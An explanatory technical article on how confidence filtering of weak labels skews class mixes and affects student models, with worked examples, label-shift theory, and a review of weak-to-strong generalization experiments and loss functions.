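# Class imbalance from confidence filtering of weak labels: how it arises, what it does to the student, and how it is corrected

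## How a confidence filter changes the mix of classes

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Training one usually takes many correctly labelled examples, which are expensive because someone who knows the subject has to label them. It is cheaper to have an existing model, or a person with less expertise, label a large pool of examples and to train the new model on those. Some of these labels will be wrong, so practitioners often keep only the ones in which the labeller has high confidence. The remaining labels are usually more accurate, but they also tend to have a different mix of classes from the original pool, because few labellers are equally confident about every class. The new model can then learn this mix as if it were the true one.

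Most of the direct evidence for this side effect comes from image classification and image segmentation, the task of assigning a class to every pixel. Fewer experiments have used language models.

### Supervisors, students and weak labels

The labeller is called the weak supervisor, or teacher, and the model that learns from it is called the strong student. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned large language models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on labels from much smaller models. The smaller models stood in for people, who must one day supervise systems more capable than themselves. In semi-supervised learning, an older field in which a model labels the unlabelled part of its own training pool, the supervisor and student are often the same size, and weak labels are usually called pseudo-labels.

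A weak label can be hard, naming one class, or soft, giving the supervisor's probability for each class, such as 0.8 for "yes" and 0.2 for "no". Burns and colleagues used soft labels for their yes/no language tasks. For chess puzzles, where the answer is a move, they used the single answer the small model gave when sampled without randomness. The supervisor's confidence is the probability it gives to its top answer, and a confidence filter keeps a label only if that probability passes a threshold such as 0.9. A supervisor is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers with confidence 0.9 are right nine times in ten, but many supervisors are not calibrated.

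To score a student, Burns and colleagues compare three performances on the same test: the supervisor's, the student's after training on weak labels, and the "strong ceiling", which is what the student's model reaches with true labels. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is

PGR = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

With a supervisor at 80%, a ceiling at 90% and a student at 85%, the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its supervisor, and 1 means weak labels worked as well as true ones. Burns and colleagues note that a student that had unlimited data and fit the weak labels perfectly would also copy the supervisor's mistakes, giving a PGR of 0. Filtering can leave the student fewer mistakes to copy. *Trust Functions* (2026), which replaces raw confidence with a learned estimate of when to trust the supervisor, reports several settings in which students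 match or beat the ceiling.

### The retained prior

The share of each class in a population is its class prior. The share of a class's examples that gets through the filter is its retention rate. The two together fix the retained prior, which is the share of each class in the filtered set:

retained prior of class k = (prior of k × retention rate of k) ÷ (the sum of prior × retention rate over all classes)

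The denominator is the fraction of the whole pool that survives. If every class has the same retention rate, the rate cancels and the mix doesn't change, however strict the filter is. Only the ratio between the rates matters, so keeping 60% of one class and 20% of another distorts the mix as much as keeping 6% and 2%.

In this example, a supervisor labels 10,000 yes/no items, half of which are truly "yes". It gives 5,000 "yes" labels and 5,000 "no" labels, and 80% of each kind are correct. A confidence threshold of 0.9 keeps 3,000 of the "yes" labels and 1,000 of the "no" labels, and 95% of each kind are now correct. The retention rates are 60% and 20%, so the formula gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for "yes" and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for "no", which makes "yes" 0.30 / 0.40 = 75% of the kept labels. The filter has raised label accuracy from 80% to 95% and shifted the mix from 50:50 to 75:25.

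(Counting by true answer instead of by label hardly changes this. The kept set holds 2,900 items that are truly "yes" and 1,100 that are truly "no", or 72.5:27.5. The student trains on the labels, so it meets 3:1.)

The filter dropped 3,050 correct "no" labels and 1,150 correct "yes" labels, so most of the usable information the student lost was about the "no" class. Of the dropped "no" labels, 76% were correct, compared with 57.5% of the dropped "yes" labels.

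Real retention rates can be far more uneven than 60% and 20%. *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification* (Bou Dagher, Bu-Dager and Zegarlinski, 2026) trained an image model on 100 labelled photographs of the sky, had it label the other 9,900, and kept the labels with confidence of at least 0.95. Averaged over five runs, the filter kept 34.5% of the labels, and 94.6% of those were correct. The shares below are calculated from the paper's counts.

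| Sky type | Share of the pool | Retention rate | Share of the kept labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear sky | 21.5% | 71.5% | 44.5% |
| Altocumulus | 7.3% | 43.0% | 9.0% |
| Cumulonimbus | 30.0% | 32.4% | 28.1% |
| Cumulus | 7.7% | 22.6% | 5.1% |
| Stratocumulus | 18.5% | 18.2% | 9.8% |
| Cirrus | 11.5% | 9.1% | 3.0% |
| Mixed | 3.5% | 4.3% | 0.4% |

The filter raised the share of clear-sky images from about a fifth to nearly half. Mixed skies, already the rarest class, fell to about 15 images out of 3,418. Training the supervisor on more labelled data narrowed the gap, but even with 4,000 labelled photographs the filter kept 93.8% of clear-sky images and only 22.7% of mixed ones.

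### What a 3:1 prior does to a student

Suppose now that a student has learned everything about the yes/no task correctly except how common the answers are, and has taken 3:1 from its training set. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, set out how a classifier's probabilities should change when the class shares change and the examples within each class stay the same. Multiply the probability of each class by the ratio of its new prior to its old one, then rescale so that the results add up to one. Write p for the true probability of "no" for some item in the balanced population. Under a 75:25 prior it becomes

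p ÷ (p + 3 × (1 − p))

The student gives an item that is 60% likely to be a "no" only a one-third probability of "no". The student's probability reaches one half when the true probability p equals 3 × (1 − p), which happens at p = 0.75. Classifiers normally give whichever answer they rate above one half, so this student answers "no" only when the true probability of "no" exceeds 75%.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved a theorem showing how to change the number of training examples in one class to get a lopsided cut-off, which engineers may want when one kind of mistake is more harmful than the other. For example, tripling the "yes" examples moves the cut-off for "no" from 50% to 75%. A confidence filter that keeps 60% of the "yes" examples and 20% of the "no" examples unintentionally has the same effect.

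The harm depends on how many items fall between the two cut-offs. Suppose the 10,000 items fall into four groups: 4,000 with a 5% chance of being "no", 1,000 with 35%, 1,000 with 65% and 4,000 with 95%. A student with the right prior gets 89% of them right. The student with the 3:1 prior changes its answer only on the 65% group, and its accuracy falls to 86%. All the new mistakes are "no" items that it now calls "yes", so the share of true "no" items it finds falls from 89% to 76%, while the share of true "yes" items it finds rises from 89% to 96%.

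Saerens and colleagues saw losses of a similar size on artificial data. They trained a small neural network on equal numbers of two classes and tested it on mixes from 10:90 to 90:10. Correcting for the true priors raised accuracy by one to two percentage points when the test mix was 70:30 or 80:20 in either direction, and by about four points at 10:90.

### Why confidence differs from class to class

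Some classes are harder to label than others, and a reasonably calibrated supervisor will be less confident on them. A clear sky looks like little else, for example, while a mixed sky has features of several other types. Rare classes are often harder, but not always. In the sky images, altocumulus is one of the smaller classes but has the second-highest retention rate, while cumulonimbus, the largest class, is kept at slightly below the average rate.

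Miscalibration can produce the same result even when the classes are equally hard. A supervisor might be right 80% of the time on both answers but report a confidence of 0.95 whenever it answers "yes" and 0.85 whenever it answers "no". A threshold of 0.9 would then keep every "yes" and discard every "no". A supervisor's scores can also be informative for one class and misleading for another. Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, labelled medical images with vision-language models, which match pictures to written descriptions and so can classify without any training on the task. On chest X-rays, a normal image got a higher "no finding" score than one showing disease only about 28% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For hernia, the corresponding figure was about 46%. A threshold on such scores would favour the wrong images for those two classes, however well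 it worked for the others.

The supervisor's training data is another source of imbalance. A model trained on only three or four pictures of mixed skies, as the sky supervisor was at its smallest budget, has little basis for confidence about them. *CoVar* (2026), a method for selecting pseudo-labels, cites earlier segmentation work in which confidence rules excluded pixels of minority classes even where the supervisor had labeled them correctly. Confidence was low there because examples of those classes were scarce.

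A supervisor model that labels without task training may also favour one answer word, or be influenced more by the wording of the question than by the item. When Xu and colleagues tried four wordings of the same prompt on a set of skin lesion photographs, up to 88% of the labels changed between wordings.

These causes can affect different classes, which makes a correction harder to choose. *When Noise Meets Long-Tail* (2026), on image segmentation, adjusts its threshold using two signals: how poorly the model has learned a class, and whether the class makes up a larger or smaller share of the model's predictions than of the labelled data. Each signal alone brought recall on the rare classes (the share of their pixels that the model finds) to about 77%. Using both brought it to 86.4%, because each helped classes that the other had missed.

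### Which kind of shift this is

The calculation with the 3:1 prior used an assumption from Saerens and colleagues that the class shares change but the distribution of examples within each class does not. This is called label shift. It is usually contrasted with covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the true label probabilities for any given input stay the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) defines label shift as keeping p(x|y) fixed and covariate shift as keeping p(y|x) fixed, where x is the input and y the label.

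A confidence filter produces covariate shift, a form of sample selection bias, in which the training examples are not a random sample. Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, sets s = 1 for examples selected for training and distinguishes four cases by what s depends on. If s depends on neither the input x nor the label y, the sample is unbiased. If it depends only on y, only the class shares change. If it depends only on x, as in covariate shift, then P(y | x, s = 1) = P(y | x), so selection adds no information about the label once the input is known. If it depends on both in a way that the inputs do not capture, the right mapping generally cannot be learned from the selected examples.

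A supervisor computes its confidence from the input, so selection by an ordinary confidence filter depends only on x. The class mix still changes, because the surviving inputs lean towards "yes". The 1,000 surviving "no" items are the ones that look most obviously like "no", whereas label shift would require them to be a random fifth of the 5,000.

The condition may not hold when the supervisor is a person. For example, if a doctor labels scans with the patient's file open and is confident because of something in the file, selection depends on information the student never sees. Zadrozny's remedy is to include every variable that affects selection in the classifier's input.

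Filtering shifts the distribution of inputs in language models' training sets. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) found that a stricter filter on mathematics questions made the labels more accurate, removed the hardest questions and cut minor topics the most. *Trust Functions* found that its learned filter concentrated on chess puzzles with low difficulty ratings. The chess task has no yes/no classes, and the shift may even have helped by acting as a curriculum that starts with easy puzzles.

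### Why students come out skewed all the same

If filtering leaves the true label probabilities for each input unchanged, a student that learns those probabilities should not be skewed, and Zadrozny shows that some learners are not. She calls a learner local if, with enough data, its output depends only on P(y|x), and global if it also depends on how the inputs are distributed. Logistic regression is local. In one demonstration, she drew 1,000 points on a line and selected them with a probability that rose from left to right, and the fitted curve and the boundary between classes did not move. On census data, with people under 30 nine times as likely to enter the training set, the harm to logistic regression shrank as the training set grew. Naive Bayes, which treats every feature as independent, got worse with more biased data. For a soft-margin support vector machine, which tolerates some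 training errors, a performance gap remained.

Neural networks that output class probabilities look like local learners in theory. One reason they don't behave like them in practice is that the theory assumes enough data. Estimates of P(y|x) are noisier where few examples were selected. A student that trains briefly on a few thousand labels, or lacks the capacity to fit the true probabilities everywhere, fits the most common inputs in its training set at the expense of the others. Where it cannot tell the answer from the input at all, it minimises its training loss by predicting the class shares of its training set, which in the example means 75% "yes".

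Hard labels make things worse, because the guarantee applies to true labels and the student trains on weak ones. An input with a 95% chance of "yes" is always labeled "yes", which rounds the chance up to 100%. If the supervisor is calibrated, this rounding is small among labels that passed a 0.9 threshold, but it leaves the student no examples that look borderline. *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding* (2026) describes the theoretical case for thresholds as heuristic, and derives the exact bias that any threshold introduces when the resulting labels are used in a later regression. That result covers only regression estimates, and nothing equally exact seems to be available for a fine-tuned language model.

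The most serious obstacle is the hard cut-off itself. Zadrozny's guarantees all require every input to have some chance of selection, but a threshold gives a large part of the input space no chance at all. Suppose the items lie evenly on a line from 0, clearly "yes", to 1, clearly "no", with the true border at 0.5, and the supervisor makes no errors. Keeping the most obvious 60% of the "yes" items and 20% of the "no" items leaves training examples from 0 to 0.3 and from 0.9 to 1. Any border between 0.3 and 0.9 fits them perfectly. A learner that puts its border midway between the two classes, as the basic support vector machine does, chooses 0.6. It then labels a fifth of all true "no" items "yes", although it makes no training errors and uses no class prior. The same learner was unaffected by the milder selection that Zadrozny studied.

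Where the border ends up depends on how the student represents the items it was not trained on. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives the example of a supervisor for film-review-style sentiment that labels a text positive if it contains "incredible", negative if it contains "horrible", and abstains otherwise. A student that only counts words can fit these labels perfectly by using just those two words, but it is then useless on every other text. A student built on a pretrained sentence representation does reasonably well on the texts the supervisor skipped. The paper's proof of when this works relies on a condition called expansion. Roughly, items without labels must have enough correctly labelled neighbours, and the student must treat neighbours alike. The condition applies to each class separately. For the under-retained class,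 the few obvious "no" items must be neighbours of the many unobvious ones, and a strong pretrained student may well satisfy this where a weak one does not.

So a skewed training set does not by itself determine how the student will behave. On the sky images, Bou Dagher and colleagues compared students trained on both the original and the filtered labels with a control trained for the same number of steps on the original labels alone. Across six label budgets, the difference in accuracy ranged from −0.65 to +0.12 percentage points. The extra labels were 95% to 98% correct but very unevenly spread across classes, and they neither did much harm nor consistently helped. The supervisor and student shared one architecture with frozen image features, so the student had little room to surpass the supervisor.

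### Corrections that assume label shift

Several standard corrections target the class shares. Per-class thresholds keep a set quota or apply a separate cut-off for each class, distribution alignment rescales the supervisor's probabilities to a target mix, and prior reweighting adjusts the student's loss or outputs. Prior reweighting usually relies on the formula of Saerens and colleagues, which assumes label shift. They state that the training examples must have been chosen by label and not by x. Elkan attaches the same condition to his theorem and warns that a non-random choice of which examples to drop can introduce bias.

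The correction can harm a student that has escaped the skew. Suppose the student has learned the true probabilities despite the 75:25 training set, so it correctly answers "no" when the probability of "no" exceeds 50%. Correcting for the 75:25 mix triples the odds of "no", so the student now gives that answer whenever its true probability exceeds 25%. It therefore answers "no" too often, whereas the skew would have made it do so too rarely. In the example with the line, the correction would move the border in the right direction, but how far depends on how steeply the student's probabilities change across the gap, and it would stop at 0.5 only by luck.

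Estimating the shares can also go wrong. A standard procedure, which Saerens and colleagues also describe, measures how often a classifier answers "no" on true "no" items and on true "yes" items, then solves for the share of "no" items that would explain its answers on new data. The skewed student from the four-group example answers "no" on 40% of the pool. With its real rates, 76% and 4%, the equation gives the correct share of 50%. But if someone measures the rates on held-out items from the filtered set, which are all easy, they might find 95% and 5%, and the equation gives 39%. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* offers a method that tolerates biased and uncalibrated classifiers, as weak supervisors often are, but it also needs the mix of items within each class to stay the same. A small random sample from the unfiltered pool, with true labels, avoids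 the problem.

The standard correction for covariate shift also fails with a hard threshold. Zadrozny's version weights each example by P(s = 1) ÷ P(s = 1 | x), so that examples that were unlikely to be selected count for more. Below the threshold, P(s = 1 | x) is zero and the weight is undefined. Lang and colleagues rule out importance weighting for the same reason, since labeled and unlabeled inputs do not overlap. One could keep a few low-confidence labels at random and weight them up, but those labels are the most often wrong, and Liu and Ziebart (2014), in *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias*, note that reweighting has large estimation errors when data are limited and the selection bias is strong.

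### Measuring the skew

The way to decide whether a student needs correcting is therefore to look at the student. In the four-group example, the relevant figures are the supervisor's score of 80% and the ceiling of 89%.

| Measure | Student with the right prior | Student with the 3:1 prior |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on "yes" | 89% | 96% |
| Recall on "no" | 89% | 76% |
| Share of "no" answers | 50% | 40% |
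| Accuracy | 89% | 86% |
| Balanced accuracy | 89% | 86% |
| PGR | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| AUC | 0.938 | 0.938 |

Per-class recall, the share of each class's items that the student gets right, shows the skew most directly. Predicted class shares show it almost as well and require no true labels, only a fair estimate of the correct shares. Balanced accuracy is the average of the per-class recalls, so it equals plain accuracy on a balanced test like the one here. It is useful on unbalanced tests, where a student can neglect a rare class and lose almost no accuracy. With 299 labelled sky images, training on the filtered labels lowered accuracy by half a point compared with the model before that stage, but it lowered macro-F1, the average across classes of a score combining precision and recall, by two points. With 100 images, it raised both.

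A wrong prior does not change AUC, because it shifts every score without reordering any. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen "no" item gets a higher "no" score than a randomly chosen "yes" item, so it depends only on the ranking of the items. Xu and colleagues judge their medical student models by AUC, which is a sound way to test whether weak labels teach a student to rank patients. Their finding that such labels stop helping once a few dozen to a few hundred expert labels are available does not depend on any cut-off. But AUC does not measure how many sick patients a student with a default cut-off would miss.

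The accuracy of the kept labels is the figure most often quoted for a filter, but it does not measure the skew. It was 95% for both classes in the 10,000-item example, and 94.6% overall in a set of sky images with hardly any mixed skies. Bou Dagher and colleagues add two figures that take little extra work once some true labels exist: the retention rate of each class and its enrichment ratio, which is the retained prior divided by the prior. The ratio was 2.07 for clear sky and 0.12 for mixed skies. These checks have to use unfiltered items. A test set cut by the same threshold would contain the same easy "no" items as the training set, and a student could score 95% on both classes in that test set while missing a quarter of the "no" items in the full pool.

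## The 2023 weak-to-strong experiments, which balanced the classes in advance

The experiments that gave weak-to-strong generalization its name were unlikely to show a skewed class mix, because Burns and colleagues balanced the classes before training any models. Their most successful training method also assumes balanced classes, so it needs changing before use on data skewed by a confidence filter.

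### Preparing the datasets

Burns and colleagues took 22 public language datasets, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, and turned each into a yes/no task. A multiple-choice question became several items, each pairing the question with one candidate answer and labeled 1 if that answer was correct and 0 if not. They aimed to keep equal numbers of right and wrong answers for each question. If one class still made up more than 55% of a dataset, they dropped items from that class at random until the classes were equal. The test sets had the same balance, so guessing scores 50% on every task.

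They then split each dataset in half. The supervisor learned from the true labels of the first half and labelled the second half for the student. The main experiments used every weak label, with no confidence filter.

Randomly dropping items by true label changes only the class shares, which makes it the cleanest way to balance a dataset. But it requires true labels, and someone with only a weak supervisor would have to drop items by weak label instead. Suppose 20% of a pool is truly "yes" and the supervisor is right 80% of the time on each class. It labels 32% of the pool "yes", and only half of those labels are correct. Randomly dropping items labeled "no" until the two labels are equally common gives a training set in which half the items are labeled "yes" but only 28% truly are.

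Models have even less opportunity to learn a class prior in the study's other two tasks. The chess puzzles have no yes/no classes. In reward modelling, the model predicts which of two chatbot replies people preferred. It scores each reply separately and turns the difference between the scores into a probability. Swapping the replies therefore reverses the prediction, so the model cannot learn that "the second reply" is the more common answer.

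Balanced classes suited Burns and colleagues' question of whether a strong model can outperform its teacher. On the language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the performance gap. But these results provide little evidence about filtering an unbalanced pool, because the supervisors trained on equal numbers of "yes" and "no" items and the students' training pools were also balanced. When the team tried a confidence filter, they took the most confident labels from each class separately, which also prevents a skew (the next section gives the results).

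Balancing can also change the task. A four-option question has one correct answer in four, but in the balanced version half the answers are correct. If the dropped wrong answers were chosen at random, the formula of Saerens and colleagues converts a 50% rating in the balanced version to 25% in the original. A student that judges answers one at a time, with a cut-off of one half, would therefore accept answers with only a one-in-four chance of being right. A student that picks the highest-rated of the four options would not have this problem.

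### The auxiliary confidence loss

After ordinary training on weak labels, the students often agreed with their supervisors more frequently than the supervisors were right, which means that they had copied some of the mistakes. To discourage this, Burns and colleagues added a second term to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. It rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, including those that contradict the supervisor:

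L = (1 − α) × CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α × CE(f(x), f̂(x))

CE is cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, which is smallest when a prediction matches its target. The student's probability of "yes" for item x is f(x), and the supervisor's is f_w(x). The student's hardened prediction, f̂(x), is 1 if f(x) is above a threshold t and 0 otherwise. The weight α sets how much this hardened prediction counts.

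The student predicts a probability for each item in a batch of 32. The training procedure sets the threshold t so that exactly half of the batch lies above it, which gives the 16 items with the highest probabilities a hardened label of 1 and the other 16 a label of 0. The student then takes a training step on the combined loss. The weight α starts at zero and rises steadily over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others, so only the supervisor's labels count at the beginning.

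Burns and colleagues note that the two terms are equivalent to one cross-entropy with a blended target, (1 − α) × f_w(x) + α × f̂(x). Suppose the supervisor gives an item a 30% chance of "yes", the student gives it 80%, and the item is in the top half of its batch, so the student's prediction is hardened to 1. Ordinary training would pull the student towards 0.3. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, which pulls the student slightly above its current 0.8. At this α, a hardened "yes" always has a target of at least 0.75, even if the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.

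With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the new loss raised the median PGR across the 22 tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. With smaller students it did slightly worse than ordinary training. Students trained with the new loss also copied fewer of their supervisors' errors.

### What "half" assumes

With a fixed threshold of 0.5, a student that started out rating nearly every item above 0.5 would get "yes" as its own target for nearly all of them, and could drift into giving every item the same answer. The moving threshold prevents this by making half of the targets in each batch "no". On most of the balanced datasets this had a small or neutral effect, and in a few settings it helped significantly.

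However, the number is a class prior. Burns and colleagues note this in a footnote, adding that for unbalanced tasks, or tasks with more than two classes, the share "should be computed explicitly from weak model predictions". They also consider the method practical only when there are few classes. With 100 equally common classes, for example, any given class is missing from 72% of batches of 32, so a quota per batch would make no sense.

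Without the adjustment, the loss fails badly on unbalanced data. If 20% of the items are truly "yes", a batch of 32 holds 6.4 of them on average. The threshold still hardens 16 items to "yes", so at least 9.6 of those 16, or 60%, are wrong. That is the best case, in which the student ranks every true "yes" above every true "no". The same calculation for other class shares gives these averages:

| True share of "yes" | "Yes" items in a batch of 32 | Hardened "yes" labels that are wrong, at least | True "no" items hardened to "yes", at least |
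|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 14.4 | 10% | 9% |
| 40% | 12.8 | 20% | 17% |
| 30% | 9.6 | 40% | 29% |
| 20% | 6.4 | 60% | 38% |
| 10% | 3.2 | 80% | 44% |
| 5% | 1.6 | 90% | 47% |

The student would do badly even with a perfect supervisor. Suppose every weak label in the 20% row is correct and certain. With α at 0.75, the true "no" items wrongly hardened to "yes" have a target of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75. A student that fits these targets, and treats new items the same way, answers "yes" to 37.5% of the true "no" items and is right on 70% of the pool, whereas answering "no" to everything would score 80%. With α at 0.5, the target for those items is exactly 0.5, and any doubt on the supervisor's part raises it above 0.5, towards "yes".

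Burns and colleagues mention this kind of problem only in passing. They tried two simpler losses that push the student's probability away from 0.5, and got negative results when the training data was highly unbalanced or when they left out the rebalancing step. They give no figures, and it is unclear from their wording whether the main loss had the same problem.

A confidence filter can create this mismatch even when the task itself is balanced. In the 10,000-item example, the filter turned a balanced pool into a training set in which 72.5% of the items are truly "yes". A batch of 32 from that set holds about 8.8 "no" items, but the median threshold would harden 16 to "no", so at least 45% of those 16 would be wrong. The threshold should therefore be based on the share of "yes" items in the filtered training set, even though that share is different in the student's eventual task.

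### Small batches and a biased estimate

Even a balanced dataset rarely gives balanced batches. If each of 32 items is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", only 14% of batches contain exactly 16 of each, and the number of "yes" items differs from 16 by 2.2 on average. At least that many items, about 7% of the batch, get the wrong hardened label however well the student ranks them. These mistakes affect both classes equally often, so they add noise near the decision boundary without biasing the student toward either class. A batch of 256 would reduce the 7% to 2.5%.

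The noise matters more when one class is rare. If 5% of the items are "yes" and the threshold marks the top one or two of each batch as "yes", in line with that rate, 19% of batches will contain no true "yes", and every hardened "yes" in them will be wrong. Setting the threshold from several hundred recent predictions would reduce this noise, but some of those predictions would come from a slightly older version of the student.

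Estimating the share of "yes" answers from weak predictions, as the footnote recommends, brings in the supervisor's bias. A supervisor that is right 80% of the time on each class labels 32% of the pool "yes" when the true share is 20%. A threshold that hardens the top 32% to "yes" is better than one that hardens half, but at least 37.5% of the hardened "yes" labels are still wrong. The loss lets the student overrule its supervisor on individual items, but the supervisor still determines how many "yes" answers there will be. Re-estimating the share from the student's predictions later in training doesn't help much, because the loss has already pushed them towards the first estimate.

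A few true labels remove this circularity, because they are enough to measure how often the supervisor answers "yes" on true "yes" items and on true "no" items. If those rates are 80% and 20%, and 32% of the supervisor's labels are "yes", the procedure that Saerens and colleagues describe estimates the true share of "yes" items as (0.32 − 0.20) ÷ (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.20. The rates have to be measured on the set the student trains on, after any filtering.

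### A replication with open models

EleutherAI, a research group that works with openly available models, repeated the language experiments with Qwen1.5 0.5B (half a billion parameters) as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B (eight billion) as the student. The group used the original study's datasets and a few others, 25 in all, but excluded four on which every model was nearly perfect. The student outperformed its supervisor on each of the remaining 21.

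EleutherAI passed items through the model one at a time, so it could not choose a threshold that split each batch in half. Instead, it used the median of the student's 32 most recent predictions as the threshold. Like the original method, this assumes that the classes are balanced.

The confidence loss beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets. If the two were equally good, 16 or more wins would happen by chance only about 1.3% of the time. But EleutherAI also ran two statistical tests that take the size of the differences into account, and neither reached the usual 5% level (p = 0.135 and p = 0.079), probably because the confidence loss did much worse on some of the other five datasets, compared with the size of its wins. The datasets are also not fully independent, since two are versions of the same science quiz.

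A weak effect for these models is roughly consistent with the original study. EleutherAI estimated where its pair of models would fall on that study's curves, and the confidence loss made little difference there. The big gains came with much larger students, which EleutherAI did not test.

The results provide almost no evidence about class skew, because EleutherAI scored its models by ROC AUC, which a shift in the prior barely changes. It also used AUC to decide when to stop training and to compute the PGR. The student in the 20% example has 70% accuracy but would have a perfect AUC of 1, because its true "yes" items have a target of 1 and its wrongly hardened "no" items have a target of 0.75. EleutherAI does not report the class shares of its datasets, and an imbalance could have gone unnoticed with this measure.

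The group tried two other losses that have no class quota. One replaces the hardened prediction with the student's own probability, which in effect penalizes uncertainty. The other trains only on items the student is unsure about, meaning those whose prediction is no further from 0.5 than the median confidence of the weak labels. This reverses the usual confidence filter, and on unbalanced data it would tend to discard more of whichever class the student finds easy. Neither loss was convincingly better than ordinary cross-entropy.

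### Later loss functions

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that labelled medical images, used only balanced datasets in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*. They fine-tuned students from the GPT-2 and Qwen families on text classification and on judging whether chatbot replies are helpful or harmless. They included the confidence loss of Burns and colleagues for comparison, with its threshold set at half of each batch.

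Their own proposal is instead a combined loss that applies reverse cross-entropy to the labels with the lowest confidence and ordinary cross-entropy to the rest. Reverse cross-entropy swaps the student's prediction and the weak label in the formula. For a weak label of 0.55, ordinary cross-entropy is smallest when the student predicts 0.55, while the reverse version is smallest when the student predicts 1, because it pushes the prediction to 0 or 1 depending on which side of 0.5 the label is on.

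The cut-off between the two groups is a single quantile for both classes, set before training so that 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of all labels count as unsure. If the supervisor is less sure of "no", most of the unsure group will be "no" labels, but the student still trains on every label, so the class mix does not change as it would under a filter.

The combined loss beat ordinary cross-entropy in all twelve comparisons on the helpfulness and harmlessness data, by 0.03 to 3.17 percentage points, though eight of the gains were under half a point. Xu and colleagues reported the best result from several settings of the combined loss, and cross-entropy has no such settings, so the small gains may come from this selection. Burns and colleagues' confidence loss beat cross-entropy in all six helpfulness comparisons but did worse in five of the six on harmlessness, where cross-entropy already scored between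 93% and 96.5%.

Reverse cross-entropy could make a class bias worse. Xu and colleagues prove that, for two classes, shrinking every label towards 0.5 by the same factor does not change which student minimises the reverse loss, and their students kept a high accuracy even when the labels were almost exactly 0.5. But this shrinking affects both classes equally and never moves a label across 0.5, whereas a supervisor biased towards "yes" might give 0.55 to a whole group of "no" items. Ordinary cross-entropy would teach the student 0.55 for that group, and a slightly higher cut-off would correct the error. The reverse loss would push the student towards certainty in "yes", and no modest change of cut-off would then correct it.

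## Language-model students trained on the labels a weak model is sure of

Burns and colleagues balanced the classes in advance, but later teams that filtered weak labels for language-model students mostly did not. A "class" here can be an answer, such as "acceptable" or the letter C, or a kind of question, such as an algebra problem or a hard one. A skew between answers can mislead the student, as in the 75:25 example. Students don't output a question's topic or difficulty, so a skew between kinds of question gives them no wrong prior that a shifted cut-off could correct, but it does leave them with less practice on some of the questions they will face.

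Two of the four teams in this section measured the difficulty of the questions their filter kept, and one of them also measured topic. Difficulty and topic were both heavily skewed. No team reported how often each answer appears among the kept labels.

### Measuring how sure a language model is

In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, Guo and Yang (2024) put each question to the supervisor several times in slightly different forms. For multiple-choice questions they reorder the options, and for maths word problems they have GPT-4o rephrase the question. They then calculate the entropy of the answers:

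entropy = −Σ p(k) × log p(k)

Here p(k) is the share of replies that give answer k. Identical replies have an entropy of 0. In one of their illustrations, the supervisor replies 2%, 5%, 10%, 10% and 5%, so the shares are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and the entropy is 1.05 (with natural logarithms). Five different answers would give 1.61. The filter keeps the half of questions with the lowest entropy.

Reordering the options also gives some protection against a skew towards one letter. If a supervisor tends to pick option B whatever it contains, the content of its answer changes as the options move. When answers are compared by content, this raises their entropy, and the filter drops those labels. Reordering does not detect a bias towards the word "acceptable", because the word moves with its option.

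*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* also measures confidence by agreement. The supervisor samples ten solutions to each maths problem, and its confidence is the share that reach the most common final answer.

The simplest measure of the supervisor's confidence is the probability it gives to its answer, which *Trust Functions* uses as a baseline. The paper averages the log-probability over the answer's tokens (the word pieces that a language model reads and writes), because longer answers would otherwise look less certain. If every token has a probability of 0.8, a two-token answer has a probability of 0.64 and a four-token answer 0.41, even though the average per token is the same. Averaging might overcorrect, because the last words of a long phrase are often easy to predict from the first ones.

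### Confidence compared with random selection

*Trust Functions* compared these ways of choosing labels on five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly on science. Its own method uses a small neural network to predict whether a weak label is correct from the supervisor's hidden state (the numbers the model computes internally) at the last token of its answer. The team trained this network on labelled questions from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, and then kept the n highest-scoring labels in each of the five sets. For every method, n was the number of labels the supervisor had got right, up to 2,000. The team did not use true labels to choose which labels to keep.

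| Labels used for training | OLMo2 13B student, taught by OLMo2 1B | Recovery | Qwen3 14B student, taught by Qwen3 0.6B | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 0% | 79.4% | 0% |
| Random weak labels | 74.7% | 12.2% | 86.0% | 86.8% |
| Most confident weak labels | 75.1% | 17.6% | 85.7% | 82.9% |
| Most confident, with five solved examples in the prompt | 77.9% | 55.4% | 86.5% | 93.4% |
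| Highest-scoring in the trust network | 80.9% | 95.9% | 87.1% | 101.3% |
| True labels | 81.2% | 100% | 87.0% | 100% |

Recovery is the student's gain over its own score before training, divided by the gain from training on the same number of true labels. PGR measures both gains from the supervisor's score instead. The untrained OLMo2 13B already scored 73.8%, compared with its supervisor's 43.1%, so the PGR would be 83% for random selection, 84% for confidence and 99% for the trust network. Most of the 83% for random selection comes from the student's ability before training.

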